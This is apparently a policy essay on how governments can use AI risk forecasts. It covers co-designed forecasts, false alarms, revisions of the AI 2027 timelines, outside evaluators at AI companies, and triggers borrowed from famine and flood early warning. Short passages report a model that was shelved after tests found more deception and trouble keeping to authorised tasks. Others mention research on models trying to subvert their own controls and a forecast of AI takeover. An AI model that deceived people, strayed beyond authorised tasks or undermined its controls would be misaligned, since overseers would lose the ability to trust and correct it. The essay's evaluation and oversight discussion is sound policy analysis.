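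For the past case, the group could return to April 2026, when an AI model first completed AISI's easier simulated network. If the ministry had committed the money then, the work would have finished in January 2027. The decision would have looked like an overreaction in early October 2026, when no large rise in attacks had appeared, but wise by November, after the reported rise in AI-assisted attacks. The group should therefore judge it by what people knew in April and what each option cost.

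The real forecast should go into the advice the minister already receives before a spending decision. A separate AI report or website would give her office one more thing to read when no decision is due.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the largest attempt to write about AI risks with governments. Governments agreed to commission it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominate members of an expert panel that advises the writers and comments on drafts. AISI provides the secretariat, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the work.

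Governments can influence the report through these nominees, but the independent experts who write it have full discretion over its content. They do not recommend policies. The UN's climate panel gives governments more power by having their delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line. That makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but the process is slow and gives each delegation a chance to soften the wording. The AI report's writers can work faster and more independently, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily ignore it.

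Bengio and colleagues published the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. AI was changing too quickly for a yearly publication to keep up, so in October 2025 they added a shorter "Key Update" on capabilities and their implications for risk. An official relying on the January edition would not have known that companies had since added safeguards because of the risk of biological weapons. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

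Shorter updates solve part of the timing problem, but the report still covers only the first half of co-design. Governments helped choose the subject and their nominees comment on drafts, but a report for more than 30 countries cannot follow each country's budget calendar or use each minister's threshold. It suits a reader who wants an overall view of the evidence. The health ministry would still need its own forecast of attacks on its hospitals, and could use the report as one source.

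### Cost, influence and weak evidence

Co-design takes time that AI forecasters may not have. In the projects that Nyamakura and colleagues studied, research teams usually had nine or more people and took three to five years. If AISI's February 2026 estimate held, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would double more than seven times in three years. Projects that users had commissioned took between a few weeks and a year, usually with smaller teams, so they are a more realistic example for AI forecasters to follow. Even willing users can tire of meetings, and users in one project found the frequent contact "too much".

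Whether co-design is worth its cost depends on the decision. At a 30% chance of an attack, hardening the hospital networks has an expected net benefit of £10 million. Spending £100,000 on co-design is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance that the ministry acts on a sound forecast by more than one percentage point. A small clinic choosing when to install a free patch could not justify that cost.

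Co-design also reaches few people directly. The Zimbabwe workshops had room for about 200 farmers a year. But attendees said the discussion also helped them appreciate the forecasts on the radio, and a few representative users can improve a message that millions receive, as in India's monsoon programme. Those representatives may differ from the people they represent, however. In 15 of the 33 projects that Nyamakura and colleagues studied, end-users took part only through someone else. The ministry would learn little about small hospitals if it invited only large ones with their own security teams.

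Users who help to choose the questions may steer the findings. A minister who does not want to spend £20 million could define a "major attack" so narrowly that the probability is bound to be low. To prevent this, the group should settle the definition before anyone makes a forecast. Forecasters should be free to add their own question and publish it alongside the minister's, and they should record their probabilities before they learn which answer the minister would prefer.

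AI companies could gain even more influence, because they know most about their models and can afford to send staff to every meeting. *Co-production of climate services* (2025) warns that poorly run projects can favour participants who are already technologically sophisticated and harm people who were left out. A company might suggest a danger threshold that sounds strict but is too high for its next model to reach. Limiting its engineer to one session reduces this risk, though the ministry then needs testers who know enough to challenge the engineer's claims.

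Evidence that co-design improves outcomes is still limited. *Stakeholder engagement in the co-production of knowledge for environmental decision-making* (Gerlak, Guido and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 109 case studies. In 65% of them, researchers reported that people had changed how they understood a problem. Only 24% reported a change in plans, decisions, practices or policies, and 6% reported a measurable change in society, such as in behaviour or well-being. Some projects may have achieved more than they reported, since effects can take years to appear, but researchers also had reasons to describe their own projects favourably. *Participation and co-production in climate adaptation* (Sartorius, 2024) criticises the field for emphasising new knowledge over other outcomes.

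Projects in which users led or everyone decided by consensus reported changes in plans or decisions more than twice as often as projects that only consulted users. Giving users more power might cause these changes, or researchers might share power more readily with users who already intend to act. No comparable studies exist for AI forecasts. A ministry that doubts the benefits could start with the mock forecast, which takes an afternoon and would show whether its officials understand the number and could use it.

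## Keep trust through false alarms, misses and revisions

Officials who helped to design a forecast can still stop relying on it. The health ministry's forecasters put the chance of a major attack on its hospitals in 2028 at 30%, so the ministry will most likely spend £20 million on defences and see no major attack. If the minister then feels misled, she may ignore the next warning, even though the first was sound.

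### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) examined how research reached decision-makers in US water management, agricultural research, North Atlantic fisheries, and El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa. It argued that information is likely to influence people who find it credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if its evidence and reasoning are technically sound, salient if it bears on a decision the user faces, and legitimate if its producers were unbiased and treated affected people and their differing views fairly.

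Improving a forecast's credibility, legitimacy or salience can damage one of the other two. Only an AI company's own staff can examine its models fully, so excluding them from a forecast makes it more legitimate but may leave out the best evidence. Consulting every hospital, union and software supplier would also make the forecast more legitimate, but it might then miss the ministry's March deadline and become less salient. Reducing the forecast to a red or amber warning may make it more salient to a minister but less credible to her technical advisers.

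Audiences also apply these standards differently. A British minister may trust a secret assessment by her own security agency, while a foreign government or a civil liberties group may not. Meeting one standard well doesn't always make up for failing another. Ceará's forecasting agency was right about the rains of 1997, but its accuracy mattered little to farmers who blamed it for late seed.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

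A decision-maker who follows the cost-loss rule should expect many false alarms. The ministry hardens its networks at any probability above 20%, so if the forecasts are well calibrated, three out of four warnings issued at 25% will be false alarms. The ambulance service, with its threshold of 5%, could be right to act on warnings that are false 90% of the time. The number of false alarms therefore does not measure how good a warning system is, but it may still affect whether people listen.

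In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), 354 people played a road-salting game like the one in Joslyn and LeClerc's earlier experiment, but with a computer's advice on whether to salt. People who got more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it included the probability of ice.

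In a second experiment with a similar game, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that probabilities were better than firm recommendations at getting people to take precautions, but worse at getting them to carry on as normal. A firm instruction to act sounds certain, so each false alarm reduces trust more than it would with a probability. Giving a recommendation and a probability together kept most of the benefit of both. Explaining how the adviser used probabilities, without giving the number, hardly helped.

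About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and field studies of these warnings conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than a similar one elsewhere. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But residents' beliefs about their local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, so it is unclear how the rate could have influenced them.

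*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and people who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The surveys rely on what people say they do, a weakness the casualty study avoids. But places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the casualty study did not account for, such as how people there live or hear warnings.

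False alarms probably do some harm, but the evidence does not support issuing far fewer warnings to avoid them. None of these studies tested officials, who get few warnings about AI and remember each one. The forecasters should tell the minister that there is a 70% chance of no major attack in 2028, and that the spending would still have been sensible if none occurred. They should say this before the ministry commits its money, because the same explanation would sound like an excuse in January 2029.

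### Over-reassurance at L'Aquila

Fear of raising a false alarm can push officials into giving false reassurance. In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in L'Aquila, in central Italy, and a local technician without official standing was predicting earthquakes from radon gas. On 31 March the government's advisory commission on major risks met in the city. Its scientists thought a large earthquake was unlikely but said they could not rule one out.

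Residents heard a more comforting message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department. He told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they were releasing energy, an idea seismologists reject. He also agreed when the interviewer suggested that people relax with a glass of wine. In the early hours of 6 April, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Hall (2011) reported in *Scientists on trial: At fault?* that local families traditionally went outside after a tremor, and that some who felt the shocks that night stayed indoors because of the official reassurance.

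Prosecutors accused six scientists and De Bernardinis of assessing the earthquake risk carelessly and giving false reassurance. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later, according to Cartlidge's *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (2015). The common claim that Italy jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake is therefore wrong about both the charge and the punishment.

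The technician's method had no scientific support, but refuting it did not mean the city was safe. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of a commission that the Italian government appointed after the disaster, explains that the daily probability of a large earthquake can rise many times over and still stay below 1%. Suppose tremors raise it from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 1,000. An official can truthfully say that there will almost certainly be no large earthquake tonight, or that one is 200 times as likely as usual. A family in a fragile stone house needs both facts, because spending the night in the car is only a small inconvenience.

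An AI official who wants to calm people after an exaggerated prediction can also be tempted to overstate how safe they are. "There is no evidence that AI will shut down our hospitals this year" might mean that testers looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody looked. The official should say which, and should not say "safe" when the evidence only supports "unlikely".

### How recent AI forecasts have scored

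Recent errors in AI forecasts have mostly been misses. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

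| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Most of the forecasters Todd compared | AI reaches an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
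| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd published his own failed forecasts, including one that gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. He gives two main reasons for the failures. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated how quickly test scores climb once they start, since a model whose score goes from 2% to 4% may be improving as fast as one that goes from 10% to 20%.

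These misses are closer to one large error than to many separate ones because they share one cause, the faster trend. They are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been no real effect. A year earlier, the record on capabilities had looked better too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such surveys to prepare for cyberattacks.

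A minister who responds by moving every forecast date forward a year may overshoot, because forecasters may already have corrected their mistakes. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025, and other forecasters have presumably learned from theirs. It is safer to ask forecasters whether their last forecasts were too early or too late, and what they have changed since.

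### How a most likely year became a prediction

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI overtakes people in 2027. They set its events in the year they thought most likely for AGI, which is the mode of their forecast. The median, the date by which there is a 50% chance that AGI has arrived, can be much later.

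Suppose, for example, that forecasters put the chance of AGI arriving before 2027 at 5%, in 2027 at 20%, in 2028 at 15% and in 2029 at 10%, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

The team disclosed the difference, but not where most readers would see it. A footnote gave the medians' later dates, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the co-authors, explained that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. The team kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change", and the post suggested reading the story as an unusually fast scenario. The story's details were even less likely. Eli Lifland, another co-author, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team gave a probability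 of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the story's AI systems develop.

The authors' dates have since moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | AGI | Medians of December 2030 (Kokotajlo) and January 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
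| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters expect it in 2027 |

Newspapers treated the January revision as a retreat, with one headline reading "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed the errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a new model's output, which was a different statistic, so the two could differ even if the forecast had not changed. They also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the website used Lifland's assumptions by default.

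Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved by about two and a half years. In October 2026, Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* still reported that it had moved from 2027 to 2034. Both dates were wrong, and by then the group had twice moved its forecasts earlier.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored their own forecasts, estimating that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 story. Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that the figure mostly reflected test scores and data centres. On the measure closest to practical use, how much AI speeds up programmers, progress was only 17% of what the story predicted. An AI 2027 author replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the story. By August the group estimated the overall pace at 70–90% of the story's (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

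The latest revision, on 10 November 2026, was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It admits that its model was wrong. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as it now appears to have done.

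This time many readers were alarmed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. It also covers many sceptics. Most of these reactions, like the revision, rest heavily on a single assessment of Anthropic by METR, so they do not confirm one another.

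### How to publish a revision

Forecasters should revise routinely, because never revising means ignoring evidence. The January coverage went wrong largely because readers had no simple before-and-after comparison. Forecasters should give the old and new medians for the same milestone in the first sentence of a revision. If they have changed the milestone or the method, they should also make one more forecast using the old one.

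They should then say what changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) does this well. It lists METR's new version of its time-horizon test, results from newly tested models, a shorter estimated doubling time, and Kokotajlo's lowered requirements for an automated coder. A reader who distrusts METR's test can see that most of the revision depends on it, and that the last change is mainly one person's judgement.

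For the health ministry, a revision might read:

> In December we put the chance of a major attack on hospitals in 2028 at 30%. We now put it at 10%, because an audit found that hospital defences would fail about 20% of the time, not the 60% we had assumed. Our view of AI models and attackers has not changed. The new figure is below the 20% threshold at which the ministry would pay for hardening. Both forecasts remain on our website, and we will score them in January 2029.

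Old forecasts need to stay visible because a single revision can look like either panic or retreat. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2070. It had moved to 2030 by late 2020 and to 2027 by the end of 2022. The move from 2028 to 2030 that made headlines was small by comparison. A full record also shows when forecasters adjust too slowly. Forecasters who expect their next revision to bring a date forward should bring it forward now, so a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they are lagging behind the evidence.

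Forecasters have to score their forecasts on a schedule, because otherwise they could wait until their record looks good. They should score every dated forecast, including those they have since replaced, and compare each with a simple baseline. They will score both the ministry's 30% and its 10%, but neither score will mean much until they have scored dozens more forecasts.

### Who checks the companies

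Critics have long accused AI companies of publicizing dangers to serve their own interests. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. Nine months later the company released the model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals.

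The accusation is plausible, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. But at least one recent public statement erred towards understatement. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less sure of that limit and called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated from the document's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders could learn this only because METR had read the private version.

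In autumn 2026 both companies agreed to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team's six members can publish without a company veto. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

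| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each of four groups |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each group publishes independently |
| Company's rights over the text | Can require redactions | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| What evaluators may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

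OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but thought the agreements fell short of the promise. The agreements are also brief. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the company's internal alignment tests, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their own controls.

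The first major result from Anthropic shows how redaction works in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that anything from 1.3 to three times would be unsurprising. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It left the main conclusions unchanged but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

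Some of the remaining evidence is open to challenge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated from test scores alone that progress had sped up 1.9-fold, though anything between 1.5 and 2.8 fitted the data. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 depends on that guess, but outsiders have much less evidence to check it. A minister can reasonably give the assessment more weight than the company's word and less than a result that a second team has reproduced.

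METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. But the company decides whom to invite, so an evaluator who needs to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A regulator could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing evaluators access in law, and by letting a few cleared officials read the unredacted text and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

Delays in issuing warnings also need a limit. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones on hacking by only four to seven months, so delaying a warning by a month would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the time defenders have to prepare. If a company needs to fix a flaw before evaluators describe it, the evaluators could still tell defenders immediately that a warning is coming and which systems to watch.

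### When a warning prevents the harm

A correct warning can look wrong if people act on it and prevent the harm. Governments and companies spent heavily to repair software that could not handle the year 2000, and when the date passed quietly, many people decided the threat had been a hoax. A US Senate committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000). Yet some countries that had started late and spent little also had few problems. The repairs prevented some failures and some of the fears were exaggerated, and either could explain why the date passed quietly.

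The same ambiguity lets forecasters claim after every quiet year that the warning worked, so they can never be shown to be wrong. To prevent this, forecasters should publish a pair of conditional forecasts before anyone acts, and say what evidence would count against each.

Suppose 100 hospital groups plan to harden their networks, but only 50 can finish before 2028. The forecasters predict that attackers will shut down 10% of the unhardened groups that year (about five) and 5% of the hardened ones (two or three). If five unhardened groups and one hardened group are shut down, the warning was probably right and the spending probably helped. If no unhardened groups are shut down, the forecasters cannot credit the hardening for the lack of shutdowns among them. If the 10% forecast had been correct and the attacks independent, the chance of that result would have been only about 0.5%.

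The comparison is imperfect because the groups that finish first are likely to be better run, and attackers may turn to the rest as easier targets. Forecasters can therefore also score the earlier steps in the forecast, which the hospitals' action does not affect. They can check whether AI models able to break into such networks existed by 2028, and use network logs to see how many attackers tried and failed. If no model had the ability and nobody tried, better defences cannot explain the quiet year.

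Forecasts of AI progress need the same discipline, because companies can slow that progress. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and three weeks later Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model. If 2027 ends without such a researcher, someone will probably blame the delay for the miss. Lifland's published estimate already rules out that explanation, because he expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. A much larger slowdown could excuse a miss, but the forecasters should say now how large it would have to be.

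## Agree in advance what each forecast will trigger

People can trust a warning and still do nothing, because nobody has agreed what to do when it arrives. Forecasters issued warnings for 11 months before the Somali famine of 2011, but donors held back, and about a quarter of a million people died. Aid agencies have since experimented with triggers, which are forecast values or test results that set off an action agreed beforehand. AI companies and legislators are now writing their own triggers.

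### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

In August 2010 the US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) predicted poor rains because of a developing La Niña, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). In February 2011 it warned that a severe crisis could follow if the April–June rains were poor. In March it warned specifically of famine, as its own *When early warning is not enough* (2012) records. By the time the UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July, FEWS NET and a UN-run partner had produced 78 bulletins and given more than 50 briefings, according to Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012).

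Donors hardly responded to the warnings until the declaration, and then they responded at once. The UN's appeal for Somalia had raised $309 million by 20 July and $625 million a month later. Aid agencies had not asked for more money as the warnings grew worse, because they thought asking was politically unrealistic.

A famine declaration is a very late signal. The UN can make one only when at least 20% of people have effectively no food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. In a region of one million people, that is 200 deaths a day. *Facing famine* reports evidence that deaths had already peaked by the time the UN declared famine in Somalia in 2011. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, put the death toll at 258,000, and Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Drought-attributable mortality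 in Somalia, 2015–2024*, cite about 256,000, half of them children under five.

### Why the warnings released so little

Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning services. Officials who paid for early action risked their careers if the predicted crisis did not come, because anyone could trace the "wasted" money back to them. If they waited and the crisis did come, they shared the blame with every other donor. If they acted and prevented it, they could not easily prove that it would have happened.

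Aid agencies had similar problems. Local staff read the warnings, but head offices made the decisions, and some local staff did not know who at head office was responsible. Some forwarded a warning by email and considered their duty done. In one agency, staff were slow to raise the alarm because they feared overspending their budget and did not know that the agency had funds for this purpose.

Politics mattered even more, because the Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the worst-affected areas and donors wanted to keep aid from reaching it. Under US law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had withdrawn from the area in January 2010, and al-Shabaab then banned it.

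Seal and Bailey conclude that an agency can respond to a warning in time only if it is present in the area, has access to the people in need, and has legal protection and enough money and capacity. A trigger can automatically provide only the money. Likewise, even a perfect trigger would not help an AI regulator that lacked the legal power to restrict a model or the staff to test it.

Donors did better in 2017. After a projection of famine in January, funding for Somalia rose from $202 million over the previous four months to $570 million over the next four. The country avoided famine, although Ouchtar and colleagues still estimate 79,600 excess deaths from the drought between 2017 and 2019. But the Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* found no dependable pattern across eight famine warnings in four countries between 2016 and 2022. Funding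 rose in the four months after three of the warnings and fell after the other five, in one case because the money had already arrived after an earlier warning. Whether a warning led to more money still depended on who received the warning.

### How forecast-based financing works

Forecast-based financing is meant to settle the argument about money before the forecast arrives. WFP and other UN agencies used it in July 2020 on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, a pilot that Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, describe in detail. A scheme of this kind has to settle five things:

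1. The hazard level. The planners chose a flood so large that it comes about once in five years.
2. The trigger probability. Preparations would begin when forecasters saw a more than 50% chance of a flood of that size, ten days ahead. The cash would go out when the river was due to rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, with about five days' notice.
3. The tolerated share of false alarms. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a 50% trigger means accepting that up to half of the alarms will be false.
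4. The ready funds. The money came from a standing UN emergency fund, so nobody had to launch an appeal.
5. The person who acts. Someone must have the authority to release the money and must record the reasons if they do not. Bailey found agencies with no record of who had decided what.

The preparation trigger was met on 4 July and the cash trigger on 11 July. WFP sent the first payments on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak. In the previous year's severe flood, cash from the same UN fund reached families 100 days after the peak.

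Planners can use the cost-loss rule to work out how many false alarms to tolerate. Bailey cites estimates that an emergency response to drought in Wajir, Kenya, costs $257 million, while early action costs $85 million. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, it is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a crisis is above 33%. In southern Ethiopia, where the figures are $1,614 million and $209 million, the threshold is 13%. Donors there should therefore accept that as many as about seven in eight alarms may be false. An official who expects to lose her job over the first false alarm will not apply that threshold, so her superiors have to approve it before the season starts.

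### What early cash achieved in Bangladesh

The 2020 pilot sent 23,434 poor households enough money each for about two weeks of food. Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 of the households chosen for payment and 2,235 that WFP had left out because they lacked a working account with the one mobile-payment company it used. Ten to twelve weeks later, 84% of the children in paid households had eaten three meals the day before, compared with 80% in the others. Life satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 2.4 in paid households and 2.0 in the others. Paid households had been more likely to move their animals to safety and to buy food before the flood, and they lost slightly less property. Their adults did not eat significantly better, and they did not borrow significantly less.

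These households were not randomly assigned. The paid group was slightly better educated, and people who keep an account active may differ in other ways that the survey could not detect. The study also compared cash with no cash, so it does not show that early cash is better than late cash. The payment may have worked partly as a warning, since only 60% of the unpaid households said they had received a warning. An earlier evaluation, *Household-level effects of providing forecast-based cash in anticipation of extreme weather events* (2019), found less stress and a lower risk of debt among recipients in the 2017 floods, but Pople and colleagues consider its sample too small and its comparison group too different.

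*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) has since tested the effect of timing directly in a randomised trial. It assigned 300 villages in Bangladesh and 138 in Nepal to receive the same cash payment either within days of a flood's peak or at least a month after it. Before the late group was paid, families in the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and reported better mental health. Once both groups had been paid, they were doing about equally well.

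The gains were small, and the trial does not capture the main risk of acting on a forecast, that it may be wrong. The researchers chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, and severe floods followed in both countries. The results would look worse if a trigger fired when no flood came or sent cash to the wrong villages. The studies support paying early when the forecast is right, but they do not show how often a forecast can be wrong before a scheme stops being worthwhile.

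The pilot also shows how hurried preparation can limit a response. WFP phoned 38,000 households in the days before the flood but paid only about 60% of them, partly because it had time to sign up only one of 16 payment companies. It could have signed up others in the dry season.

### Triggers in company frameworks and in law

The nearest equivalent in AI is the capability threshold. A company's safety framework lists dangerous capabilities, describes one or more levels of each, and states which safeguards the company must have when a model reaches each level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, and the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough.

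Like the flood scheme, such a framework sets a hazard level and an action, but it usually gives no probability or date. The action starts only once a model already has the capability, so a hospital gets no extra time to prepare.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further by requiring companies that sign it to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They must also set points during development at which they will test a model again. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The Code's weakness is that the forecast doesn't trigger any action. A company that expects to cross a threshold in six months must tell the EU's AI Office, but nobody has to start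 preparing hospitals or banks. Companies also don't have to publish the full frameworks that contain these forecasts, so a hospital may never learn the expected date.

In the United States, the federal triggers are still proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

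| Proposal | What would set off government action | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | An evaluation that finds a model dangerous | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A company's wish to release an advanced model, which would need approval | Approval before release does not cover a company's own use of the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Findings by government evaluators inside companies; the government could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

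### Two results that did bind OpenAI, up to a point

In August 2026, OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold worked as a good trigger should, because doubt about Astra was enough to delay its release by a few weeks. The threshold also led to stronger safeguards, but it did not prevent the release of Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

That counts as success only if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI judged that itself. Under its 2025 framework, a group of staff advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. In the flood scheme, by contrast, WFP could not override the river gauge reading.

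The other case went further. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a product because of the result, so its standards did affect its decision. But it had a successor ready within two months, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have made the same choice if the next model had been a year away.

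### The arithmetic of lead time

If a measure takes 18 months to start, planners must trigger it at least 18 months before the capability arrives. Nobody knows the arrival date, so planners have to choose how much risk of being late they will accept. The table uses the invented forecast from the earlier discussion of dates, in which the median arrival date is the end of 2029.

| Measure triggered at the end of | Measure starts at the end of | Chance that the capability arrives first |
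|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 2027 | 15% |
| June 2027 | 2028 | 35% |
| June 2028 | 2029 | 50% |
| June 2029 | 2030 | 60% |

If a government starts work on a measure 18 months before the median forecast date, the measure has a 50% chance of being late. A government that will accept only a 15% chance should have started in June 2026, three and a half years before the median date.

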